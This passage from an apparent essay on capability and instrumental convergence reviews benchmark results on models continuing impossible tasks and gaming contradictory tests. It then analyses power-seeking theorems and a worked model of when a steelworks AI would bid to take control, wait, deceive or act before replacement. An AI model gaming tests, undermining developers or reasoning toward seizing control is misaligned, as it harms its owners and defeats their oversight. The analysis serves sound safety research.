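| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more ordinary tasks than any other model, yet it wrongly continued with impossible ones more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. A model can evidently be good at doing tasks without being as good at rejecting impossible ones. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than two larger ones, although they say that the Qwen models improve steadily with size. In the older Llama 3.1 family, the largest model wrongly continued more often than the next largest. Cheng and colleagues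 attribute the difference between the families to how their developers trained them.

Some of these errors may have causes other than a failure to notice that the task was infeasible. The largest Llama model often used no tools but offered partial answers or suggestions instead of the required signal to stop. Cheng and colleagues also report that models answered many of the infeasible tasks correctly, perhaps because they had memorised the answers. But their count of these correct answers for each model exactly matches the total number of tasks on which that model continued, so it is unclear how often models answered correctly.

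When one model planned and another carried out the plan, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%, depending on the pair. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the planner has to list what a task requires before work starts, which exposes a missing tool. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate when working alone, but Qwen3.5-122B was a better planner. A planner that rejected every task would have a rate of zero, so these rates mean little without knowing how many feasible tasks each pair also rejected.

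*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested models on programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to treat 7 as not prime. The instructions gave the specification priority, so a model that passed the tests had broken its instructions. On a set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one test was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On a set of shorter problems with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

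A model that breaks the specification to pass contradictory tests has replaced an infeasible aim with a feasible one that its user didn't want. GPT-5 could usually tell that something was wrong, because its rate of doing this fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers let it report a faulty task and stop. The rate for another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 broke the specification 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flaw it found.

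More capable models generally broke the specification more often, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This trend may arise partly because Zhong and colleagues counted only attempts that passed the tests, so a weaker model that tried to break the specification and failed would look better behaved than it was. The results could therefore mean that more capable models are more willing to substitute a different aim, or only that they are better at achieving it.

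An agent can also adopt an aim that nobody gave it and that it is unlikely to achieve. In Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), outside testers said that an early version's unsanctioned attempts to undermine its developers' intentions would probably not have worked. That alone doesn't show that the model overrated its chances, since it may have known the attempts were unlikely to work and made them anyway because they took little effort.

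## Whether capable agents converge on the same sub-goals

Agents that misjudge their own abilities will often choose worse sub-goals than agents that judge them accurately. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, capable agents with very different final goals will share sub-goals such as surviving and acquiring resources.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom gets from the usefulness of these sub-goals to their pursuit in a single sentence. With the missing premises added, the argument runs as follows:

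1. Having certain things, such as resources, would help with most final goals.
2. A capable agent recognises this.
3. It can get them at an acceptable cost, and has no better option.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs them.
5. So it pursues them.

Capability matters most in steps 2 and 3. Recognising what would help takes intelligence, and Bostrom writes that, other things being equal, the "likelihood that an agent will recognize the instrumental values it confronts increases" with its intelligence. Getting what would help can also take skills, resources and access. The doctor on the ship without penicillin managed step 2 but failed at step 3. In the model of her decision, step 1 means that g is above zero for most final goals, and step 3 means that p × g is greater than c.

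Step 1 depends a little on capability, because oil is of little use to an agent without an engine. Step 4 depends mainly on the agent's values, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, we can infer almost nothing about those from its intelligence.

The words "no better option" in step 3 mean that a sub-goal has to be better than everything else the agent could do, not just better than doing nothing. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* imagines someone who wants to get to San Francisco and can buy a plane ticket for $20,000. Buying it is better than staying at home, but another seller is asking $400. Broad sub-goals meet this requirement more easily than narrow ones. Few ambitious projects go better with no resources at all, but an agent that wants ore can usually find something better than a pickaxe.

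For this reason, the thesis predicts kinds of behaviour rather than particular actions. Someone playing against a strong chess engine can be confident of losing without being able to guess its next move. Bostrom similarly expects a superintelligence to pursue the convergent sub-goals in ways that nobody has thought of.

### Weak agents and the charge of emptiness

Bostrom applies the thesis only to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", so it isn't refuted when less capable agents pursue sub-goals that don't work, as Hobbes did. Similarly, a beginner's blunders aren't evidence against the claim that strong chess players tend to find the same moves.

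Many infeasible sub-goals are also bad ways of pursuing a convergent one. A merchant and an alchemist trying to make gold both want resources, but the alchemist's method can't work. Weak agents might therefore agree on the broad sub-goal but differ widely in how they pursue it.

A weak agent can also pursue a convergent sub-goal because it misjudges its chance of success. Like the doctor who overrated her chance of finding penicillin, an AI might try to seize control of a company when it has almost no chance of succeeding. An AI's attempt to gain power therefore doesn't show that it has reasoned well.

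Restricting the thesis to sufficiently intelligent agents can also make it true by definition. Suppose an AI that proves difficult theorems doesn't try to acquire anything. A defender of the thesis could say that it isn't intelligent enough yet. If the defender says this about every counterexample, "sufficiently intelligent" comes to mean "picks the sub-goals the thesis predicts".

Even if intelligent agents always chose the right sub-goals, the convergence thesis would still make a claim about the world, because the right sub-goals might be different for every final goal. If each goal required its own special material, nobody could trade one material for another, and machines never broke down, perfect reasoners would have few sub-goals in common. Bostrom thinks the real world is different because energy, matter and time are useful for almost anything, but he could be wrong. Researchers can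 also test intelligence, in his sense of the word, on tasks that have nothing to do with power.

This reply gives the thesis content but leaves open how much intelligence is enough. Skill in one area also doesn't guarantee skill in another, as Cheng and colleagues found when they gave models impossible tasks. Defenders could make the thesis testable by choosing a measure of intelligence in advance and predicting that agents with higher scores will pursue convergent sub-goals more often. Researchers have begun to check this prediction in AI models.

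### From what would help to what agents pursue

Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit separates step 1 from step 5. In his bank-robbery example, the argument fails at step 4. Thorstad adds that predictions of disaster need a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. They need what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. By comparison, most people want to be paid, fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

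Thorstad argues that people don't try to rule the world because they expect to fail and because most of them don't find the idea attractive. A more capable agent would have less reason to expect failure, but greater capability wouldn't by itself make ruling the world more attractive. So a prediction that very capable AI systems will seize power has to include some reason to think they won't mind doing so.

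Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values could be bad enough for it to take control away from people. It might care far too little about people losing control. Or it might care about this to some extent but value something else so much that the amount it could get would outweigh the harm. Suppose an AI gains one unit of value for each tonne of steel it makes and loses 10,000 units if it takes control away from people. It has no reason to take control for an extra 2,000 tonnes, but it does for an extra 50,000. How much extra steel it could make depends on its capability, so an agent can gain a reason to take control as it grows more capable, even if its values never change.

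Thorstad doubts that training will produce values like these. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained that its purpose would be to reduce suffering. He takes this as a sign that language models understand what people mean even when instructions are badly worded.

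The answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but the way some models behaved in Huang and colleagues' tests makes it much weaker evidence of what the model would do. Thorstad is right that the possibility of bad values is not enough. The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could care only about steel, but not that anyone is likely to build one. His objection doesn't rule out the more modest prediction that capable agents will often gather resources when doing so takes little effort and doesn't conflict with anything else they care about.

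### What it takes to promote a goal

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin thinks step 1 is too vague to support a frightening conclusion, even though it looks like the safest part of the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argues that whether an agent has a reason to gather resources depends on whether doing so would promote one of its goals, so the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but it isn't obvious what baseline to compare that likelihood with.

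Sharadin goes through three answers using an academic called Artie:

- More likely than if Artie did nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it as long as he doesn't contact anyone. Doing nothing is the way to get the job, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does.
- More likely than if Artie didn't do this particular thing. Suppose he is sure to get the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Then writing to the chair doesn't promote his goal, although it guarantees him the job.
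- More likely than it was beforehand. Artie wants tenure. His chance is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes now and then, and 0.001 if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance is already about 0.91. Publishing now and then would lower it to 0.75 and so count as working against his goal, though it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a specific alternative. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given X than given Y. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

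This affects Bostrom's argument because a comparison can be true without being alarming. A man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, but that is a reason to avoid him only if he has no other options. Similarly, gathering extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin suggests that a basic income for every agent, including artificial ones, would prevent them from facing such a choice.

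Sharadin rejects the more worrying claim that gathering extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a dollar will do as well as a million. If he wants to be middle-class, a vast fortune would prevent that.

A defender can accept that promotion is a matter of comparison, because a rational agent compares all its options anyway, and the example of the $20,000 plane ticket also depends on such a comparison. The disagreement is then about how often extreme amounts are better than moderate ones. Bostrom answers the stick-of-gum example with an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent can get resources without giving anything up and has nothing better to do, it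 has a reason to continue.

Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Even an agent that always wants more paperclips might do better to aim for a moderate amount of steel, because pursuing an extreme amount is harder and can go wrong in worse ways. Suppose the agent with 32 paperclips is 99.9% sure it has counted correctly. More resources could raise its chance of achieving its goal by at most 0.001. If trying to get them carries a 0.002 risk that people will object and melt down the paperclips, the attempt isn't worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. If the agent were capable enough to cut that risk to 0.0001, the attempt would be worthwhile when its chance of succeeding was above 0.1.

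Sharadin's point about pursuit therefore applies most strongly to agents that would find extra resources difficult or dangerous to get, and much less to the superintelligence Bostrom has in mind, which could expand easily. Goals with an immediate deadline, like buying the gum, remain exceptions at any level of capability. Neither philosopher establishes what share of AI systems would have such goals.

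Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. Having a million dollars doesn't make the world any more like one in which he has gum, so on this account most goals give no reason to gather money. But picking up the car keys is sensible for someone who wants chocolate in the house, even though it doesn't make the world much more like one with chocolate there. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually add probability back in, which leads back to his argument about comparisons.

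### Agents with random desires

Gallow tests the thesis by assuming as little as possible about what an agent wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly scores how much she wants each way the world could turn out, including what she herself does. Before the scores are drawn, every outcome has the same expected score, and knowing one score gives no information about the rest. Sia always picks the option with the highest expected score.

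If Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her richer or keep her alive. With three or more options, however, Gallow finds that she favours certain kinds of choice.

Sia favours options that leave less to chance. Suppose two of her three options each lead to a known outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If every outcome's score is drawn from the same normal distribution, she picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35% of the time. The coin toss is worth the average of two random scores, and an average is less likely than a single score to be very high. If the third option could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, she would pick it about 26% of the time.

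The agent also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. The possible outcomes are A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with her new desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her old desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow regards the tendency to preserve desires as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

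Finally, Sia prefers options that lead to more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day for ten days and the game ends when she takes one. She will wait on the first day unless the first prize is her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow doesn't think these tendencies give much support to predictions of catastrophe. Attacking humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because nobody knows how people would respond, and a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices. A preference for having more choices later also differs from a preference for survival. If Sia could either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and would face the same choice again each time she played and survived, she would probably play. He also points out that a tendency can make an action more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are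 more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

Sia's random desires are unusual, though. An agent that wants paperclips prefers two million to one million and hardly cares about the colour of the factory, so its scores for similar outcomes are closely related. Gallow's method scores each outcome independently, which almost never produces that pattern. Resources help an agent get more of something, and most of his agents would have no general use for them because they rarely want more of anything. The roulette example also depends on unrelated scores, in this case for stopping safely after one round and stopping safely after two. An agent that wanted to calculate digits of pi would value those outcomes almost equally and refuse to play.

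Gallow chooses unrelated scores because he thinks the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect some desires more than others. But even if all desires are possible, some may be more probable than others. Gallow treats the random draw as a concession to Bostrom, and he considers it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do it.

*Instrumental convergence* counts goals differently. It considers goals that a computer program of 20 to 1,000 bits could express, and calls a strategy convergent if it seems to be the best way to achieve at least 90% of them. Such short programs favour orderly goals like "more paperclips", which makes convergence on acquiring resources more likely. But the 90% cut-off is arbitrary, and the article relies on intuition to judge which strategies meet it. Neither way of counting is based on how developers train AI systems.

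Gallow also rejects the suggestion that a superintelligent agent would be more willing to pursue resources because acquiring them would have only small drawbacks for it. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, he argues, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about its desires. This is right about some drawbacks, such as disliking the work. But an attempt also uses up time and materials that the agent could have used for its final goal, and c measures this loss in the doctors' model. A doctor who can search the hold in five minutes instead of an hour takes less time away from her patient, or from a game of chess if that were what she cared about. An agent that needs less time and material to get the same resources will usually give up less of whatever it wants.

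### What the power-seeking theorems assume about capability

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a score, and a policy specifies the agent's action in every state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

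They define the power of a state s by how well an optimal policy would do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total reward from following an optimal policy starting at s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step.

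Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. If an agent has n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

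Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an action that leads to more options tends to be optimal. Here "tends" means that, for any reward function, if you rearrange its scores among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

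This result assumes that the agent is highly capable. Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a reasonable way to represent "highly intelligent agents". An agent following an optimal policy makes the best of every opportunity in the environment, so it never overestimates its chances, overlooks an option or pursues an infeasible sub-goal. Step 2 of the stepwise argument therefore holds automatically, as does the requirement in step 3 that the agent has no better option. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn.

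The definition of power also assumes optimal behaviour, so it can be misleading about a limited agent. Suppose one room contains five prizes with random values, but an agent has to solve a hard puzzle to reach any of them except the first. A second room contains two such prizes on an open table. An optimal agent has a power of 5/6 in the first room and 2/3 in the second. An agent that can't solve the puzzle can expect only 1/2 in the first room, so it would be better off in the second, even though an optimal agent has more power in the first.

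An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal, so the theorem isn't true by definition, even though power means being able to do well. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. If the rewards are random, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Seeking power can be a detour, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how the environment is laid out.

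Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that a similar result can hold for agents that aren't optimal. Their example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. He can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways, and dying has the highest value in only two of them.

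The proof depends on being able to redirect Pac-Man's choice by changing the values. If some assignment makes him choose the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes him choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him choose the apple. Therefore, for every assignment that leads to death, there are two that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property retargetable. The table shows the results of applying four procedures to the six assignments.

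| How Pac-Man chooses | Assignments in which he is more likely to survive than die |
|---|---|
| Picks the outcome he values most | 4 of 6 |
| Picks the outcome he values least | 4 of 6 |
| Picks at random | 6 of 6 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0 of 6 |

Pac-Man survives just as often when he picks his least favourite outcome as when he picks his favourite, because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die. So the theorem covers some very poor decision-makers. But it doesn't support Bostrom's claim that agents come to share sub-goals by recognising what is useful, because some of the agents it covers, such as a Pac-Man who chooses at random, don't recognise what is useful.

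Capability matters because it limits which outcomes an agent can be redirected towards. The *Pac-Man* example assumes that Pac-Man gets whichever outcome he picks. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a trap-filled Atari game that AI agents long found very hard. Suppose a training method is so weak that the player never gets out of the first room. Placing a large reward in the tenth room won't change where the player ends up, so the tenth room doesn't count as an option for an agent trained this way. A stronger method could produce a player that goes wherever the reward is. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training will be more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power. For a limited agent, the theorem applies only to the outcomes it can be steered to, which may be few.

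Thorstad has two further objections to the original theorem, which also apply to other arguments that count this way. The first is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, an AI trained to accept shutdown may never have come close to resisting it.

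His other objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. If that prediction is sound, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

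A defender should probably accept that counting states isn't enough and say which differences between states matter to most goals. Staying switched on lets an agent make steel, cure diseases or write poems, and many plausible goals are about things like these. Few are about which sheep the agent is counting. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on an assumption about what goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorem can't supply that. In its own field the question is much like the one about Gallow's random desires. [Christian Tarsney's results add that convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-total power.]

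### Whether convergence belongs to plans or to agents

Some writers hope to avoid assumptions about an AI's goals by looking at plans instead. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made such an argument in 2023. He considers a plan chosen at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen. The plan is known only to achieve something extraordinarily ambitious, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He thinks the danger comes from the task rather than from malice, because most ways of doing something so difficult involve gaining a great deal of control over the world.

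Bostrom claims that, for most final goals, agents that want different things will pursue some of the same sub-goals. Bensinger's claim is instead about most of the plans that would achieve a single goal. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, most plans for emulating a brain might be dangerous even if most goals gave an agent no reason to attempt anything on that scale.

Bensinger's claim also depends on how an agent chooses. "Most plans" has no definite meaning until someone decides how likely each plan is to come up, and favouring short plans is one choice among many. An AI that hates lying will settle on different plans from one that doesn't mind it. Suppose the best safe plan for some task has a 0.6 chance of success and the best dangerous plan has a 0.9 chance. Those chances are facts about the world, but whether an agent gives up the extra 0.3 for safety depends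 on the agent. The danger would come entirely from the task only if there were no safe plan at all.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem has a similar limit. It concerns how a procedure turns values into choices, so it doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who always picks the ghost whatever his values, even though he faces the same maze and fruit as the others.

The count of plans still matters. Someone who slides a partition into the middle of a box of gas will find almost exactly half the molecules on each side, because nearly all arrangements of the molecules are close to even. A device that tracked every molecule and opened and closed the partition at the right moments could produce a different result. Similarly, if nearly all successful plans were dangerous, an AI trained only to succeed might end up with a dangerous one unless something steered it away. Developers do steer AI systems during training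 by rewarding some ways of succeeding and penalising others. Whether this steers them well enough depends on the training, and we can't determine that by imagining a random plan.

Bensinger picks his random plan only from plans that would succeed, but a real agent has to choose before it knows which plans those are. A weak agent may choose a plan for gaining control that can't work, or reject a safe plan that would have worked because it underestimated its own skill. Even if Bensinger is right about the plans that succeed, his claim doesn't predict which plans a weak agent will try.

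## How growing capability changes which sub-goals make sense

An agent that judges its chances correctly won't waste effort on hopeless plans. But two agents with the same final goal and equally accurate beliefs can still have good reason to pursue different sub-goals, because one of them can do more. The ship's doctor, for example, needed the captain's help only because she had no penicillin. The sub-goals on Bostrom's list depend on ability in the same way.

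### What a weak agent has reason to want

Bostrom gives two reasons why acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for a weak agent. It may lack an efficient way to get them, or the technology to turn raw matter into anything useful. Both obstacles shrink as technology improves. Suppose a distant deposit of ore would add 0.02 to an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, but trying to fetch it would subtract 0.05. The agent should leave the ore alone even if it is certain to get it. If better machines cut the loss to 0.001, the agent should try whenever its chance of getting the ore is above 0.05.

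Whether acquiring resources is worthwhile can depend as much on an agent's rivals as on its technology. Bostrom thinks an agent competing with others of similar power may gain little from trying, since the others may claim everything first. He also thinks an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. But an agent that could become the first superintelligence, and whose goal is fairly open-ended, would value more intelligence enormously, because it might then be able to shape the whole future.

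A weak agent also has reasons that a stronger one would lack. Sharadin describes a common reading of Immanuel Kant's argument that people have a duty to help others at least sometimes. On this reading, agents with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are, so they have reason to want a world where people tend to help one another. Sharadin compares this argument with Bostrom's thesis because both Kant and Bostrom infer what agents have reason to do without knowing much about their goals. Kant's conclusion is reassuring, though, while Bostrom's is alarming.

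The two arguments are compatible because they concern different agents. Kant's depends on the agent needing help, while Bostrom's is strongest for an agent that could do nearly everything alone. But even a limited agent can want to live among helpful people without wanting to be helpful itself, since it might do best by accepting help and never giving any. If it doesn't care about the others, it has reason to help only if they would notice its selfishness and respond to it. An agent that became good at hiding its selfishness could therefore lose its reason to help long before it stopped needing help.

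### The threshold for a bid for power

Suppose an AI runs a steelworks and wants as much steel as possible. It can cooperate with its owners, or it can try to take control of the company from them. Let C be the value it places on cooperating, S the value of a successful bid for control, and F the value of a failed one. If the bid succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p × S + (1 − p) × F. This is greater than C when

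p > (C − F)/(S − F)

If cooperating is worth 0.6, failing 0 and succeeding 1, the AI should make the bid only if its chance of success is above 0.6. If cooperating is worth 0.9, the chance must be above 0.9. In general, if cooperating is worth C, failing F and succeeding S, the threshold is (C − F)/(S − F). This is the success threshold c/g from the doctors' model, where c is what the agent loses by trying and failing (C − F) and g is the difference between success and failure (S − F). The doctor who could search the hold had a C of 0.30, an F of 0.25 and an S of 0.75, which gives the same threshold of 0.10.

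| The AI's situation | C | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation goes fairly well | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cooperation goes very well | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The owners are about to replace the AI | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A failed bid has only mild consequences | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The AI would hate to deceive anyone | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An AI with little to lose will make a bid even when it is unlikely to succeed, so a plan to replace it could prompt the bid its owners fear. Treating failed bids leniently also lowers the chance of success it needs. In the last row, the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, which lowers the value of both success and failure by 0.2. If it disliked deception so much that even success was worth less than the 0.6 it gets from not making a bid, no chance of success would be high enough.

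Carlsmith analyses the choice similarly, using the example of an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system to steal money. The company can make the theft harder, which lowers p, or treat her well enough that she would hate to lose her job, which raises C. It can also hire people who dislike stealing. Carlsmith calls shaping what an agent can do "option control" and shaping what it wants "motivation control". He thinks discussions of AI have concentrated on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and have neglected combinations of the two.

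Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI unsure of defeating humanity is less likely to succeed than an overwhelmingly powerful one. It also has less reason to fight instead of cooperating. Doubling an agent's chance of success can therefore more than double the danger, if it takes the agent past the threshold at which it prefers fighting to cooperating.

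### The treacherous turn

Suppose the steelworks AI has a threshold of 0.6, and three upgrades raise its chance of successfully taking control from 0.05 to 0.3, then 0.55, then 0.8. It cooperates after the first two upgrades and tries to take control after the third. Its goals stay the same, and its reasoning is sound throughout.

Bostrom calls such a change a "treacherous turn". *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a scenario in which people fail to expect one. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. After years of good data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they improve it, so they release it. The trend they relied on was real, but all the systems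 that produced it were on the same side of the threshold.

In Bostrom's best-known version of the treacherous turn, the AI deliberately behaves well while it is weak so that people will let it grow strong. But a treacherous turn doesn't require pretence. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum article, an agent may prefer trade and coordination until it can take what it wants by force. While it was weak, such an agent may never have thought about taking control, and could truthfully have told its developers it had no plans to. Pretence becomes useful once the agent foresees that it will want to try to take control later, because revealing this would reduce its chance of success.

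Bostrom also describes an AI that changes course because it thinks of a new method. Its final goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it pursues this by giving helpful answers and earning money. It gets better at both as it becomes more intelligent, and eventually it realises that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Greater capability changes which options the AI thinks of, as well as its chance of carrying them out. A developer who had only estimated the AI's chance of seizing power would not have anticipated this change of method.

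The formula gives the chance of success at which a bid becomes better than cooperating forever, but an agent may do better by waiting. If the steelworks AI has a 0.8 chance now and expects a 0.95 chance next year, it should wait, provided nothing is likely to go wrong before then. If there is a 0.3 chance that its owners will replace it first, waiting gives it only a 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, chance of success, so it should act now. This ignores the steel it would make during the year. An agent could therefore make its bid well after it passes the threshold, and people might cause it to act sooner by threatening to intervene.

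All this assumes that the AI knows its chances of success. Suppose a bid has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, but the AI believes the chance is 0.7. It makes the bid and can expect only 0.1, when cooperating would have given it 0.6. Its owners would probably catch it and learn what it wanted. The AI could also make the opposite mistake. If the true chance is 0.95 but it estimates 0.4, it goes on cooperating when a bid would have served its goal better. Its good behaviour then depends on an error that more experience or a better model might correct.

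Early failures of this kind are more likely if many AIs face the choice, or one AI faces it many times. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, the threshold for trying is 0.6, and the AI's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single estimate will pass the threshold only about 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 50 independent estimates passes is about 68%. If language models overrated their chances of taking control as they did their chances on Barkan and colleagues' programming tasks, people would probably see some clumsy attempts before a competent one. This isn't guaranteed, because errors on short coding tasks are weak evidence about such a different decision, and a model might learn from the failed attempts of others.

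### Power as a larger set of lotteries

The threshold depends on C, F and S, and an outsider may not know any of them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney investigates how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance decides, with fixed probabilities, at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes.

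A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each point where it has a choice. Following a strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Each position in the tree therefore offers the agent a set of lotteries, and Tarsney treats having more power as having a larger set. A more capable agent would usually have more strategies, and so a larger set of lotteries.

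Tarsney then gives the agent a random utility function, which scores each outcome between 0 and 1. He assumes that swapping scores between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, that no range of assignments has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the scores are independent. But under his first assumption, a utility function that always favors more steel is no more likely than one with the same scores shuffled among the outcomes, so Thorstad's doubts about reasoning from rearranged values apply here too.

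Suppose an agent cares only about which port a ship ends up in. In one position, the ship will go to Lisbon whatever the agent does. In another, the agent can choose Lisbon or Oslo. If agents' preferences are random, half prefer Oslo and will take the second position. The other half prefer Lisbon, which they can get from either position, so if they toss a coin, the second position attracts three-quarters of all agents. Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to.

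Proposition 2 covers a stronger kind of advantage. Suppose each port has a 1/3 chance in the first position, and in the second the agent can raise any one port's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three ports will choose the second position and raise the chance of its favourite. The second position lets the agent shift the probabilities in any direction, whereas in the Oslo example the extra choice helped only some agents. Tarsney proves that a random agent will almost certainly choose an advantage of this kind.

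Gallow has complained that it is easy to define power so that its usefulness becomes trivial. Tarsney agrees that these two results are elementary, but he points out that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will also accept at least a small chance of a bad outcome to get there. The ports example shows how much the acceptable risk can vary. Suppose a failed attempt to reach the second position is worth 0 to the agent. An agent that gives one port a score of 1 and the others 0 values the first position at 1/3 and the second at 1/2, so it needs a chance of success above (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. An agent that gives two ports a score of 1 and the third 0 values the positions at 2/3 and 3/4, so it needs a chance above 8/9. Both agents want more power, but the one that scores two ports at 1 needs much better odds because it already values the first position fairly highly.

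Tarsney also uses the results to support more specific sub-goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one it gets by doing nothing. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival can only add to its options. By the same reasoning, survival adds nothing for an agent too weak to affect the outcome. Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries either, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. But the information helps only if the agent could act differently because of it.

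In most real choices, each option gives the agent something the other doesn't. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of positions by power can cover all such cases and still predict what random agents tend to choose. To see why, compare two new positions. The first lets the agent rule out any one port, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. The second lets it raise any one port's chance to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the other two.

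| Agent | Scores for the three ports | Value of ruling out a port | Value of favouring a port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

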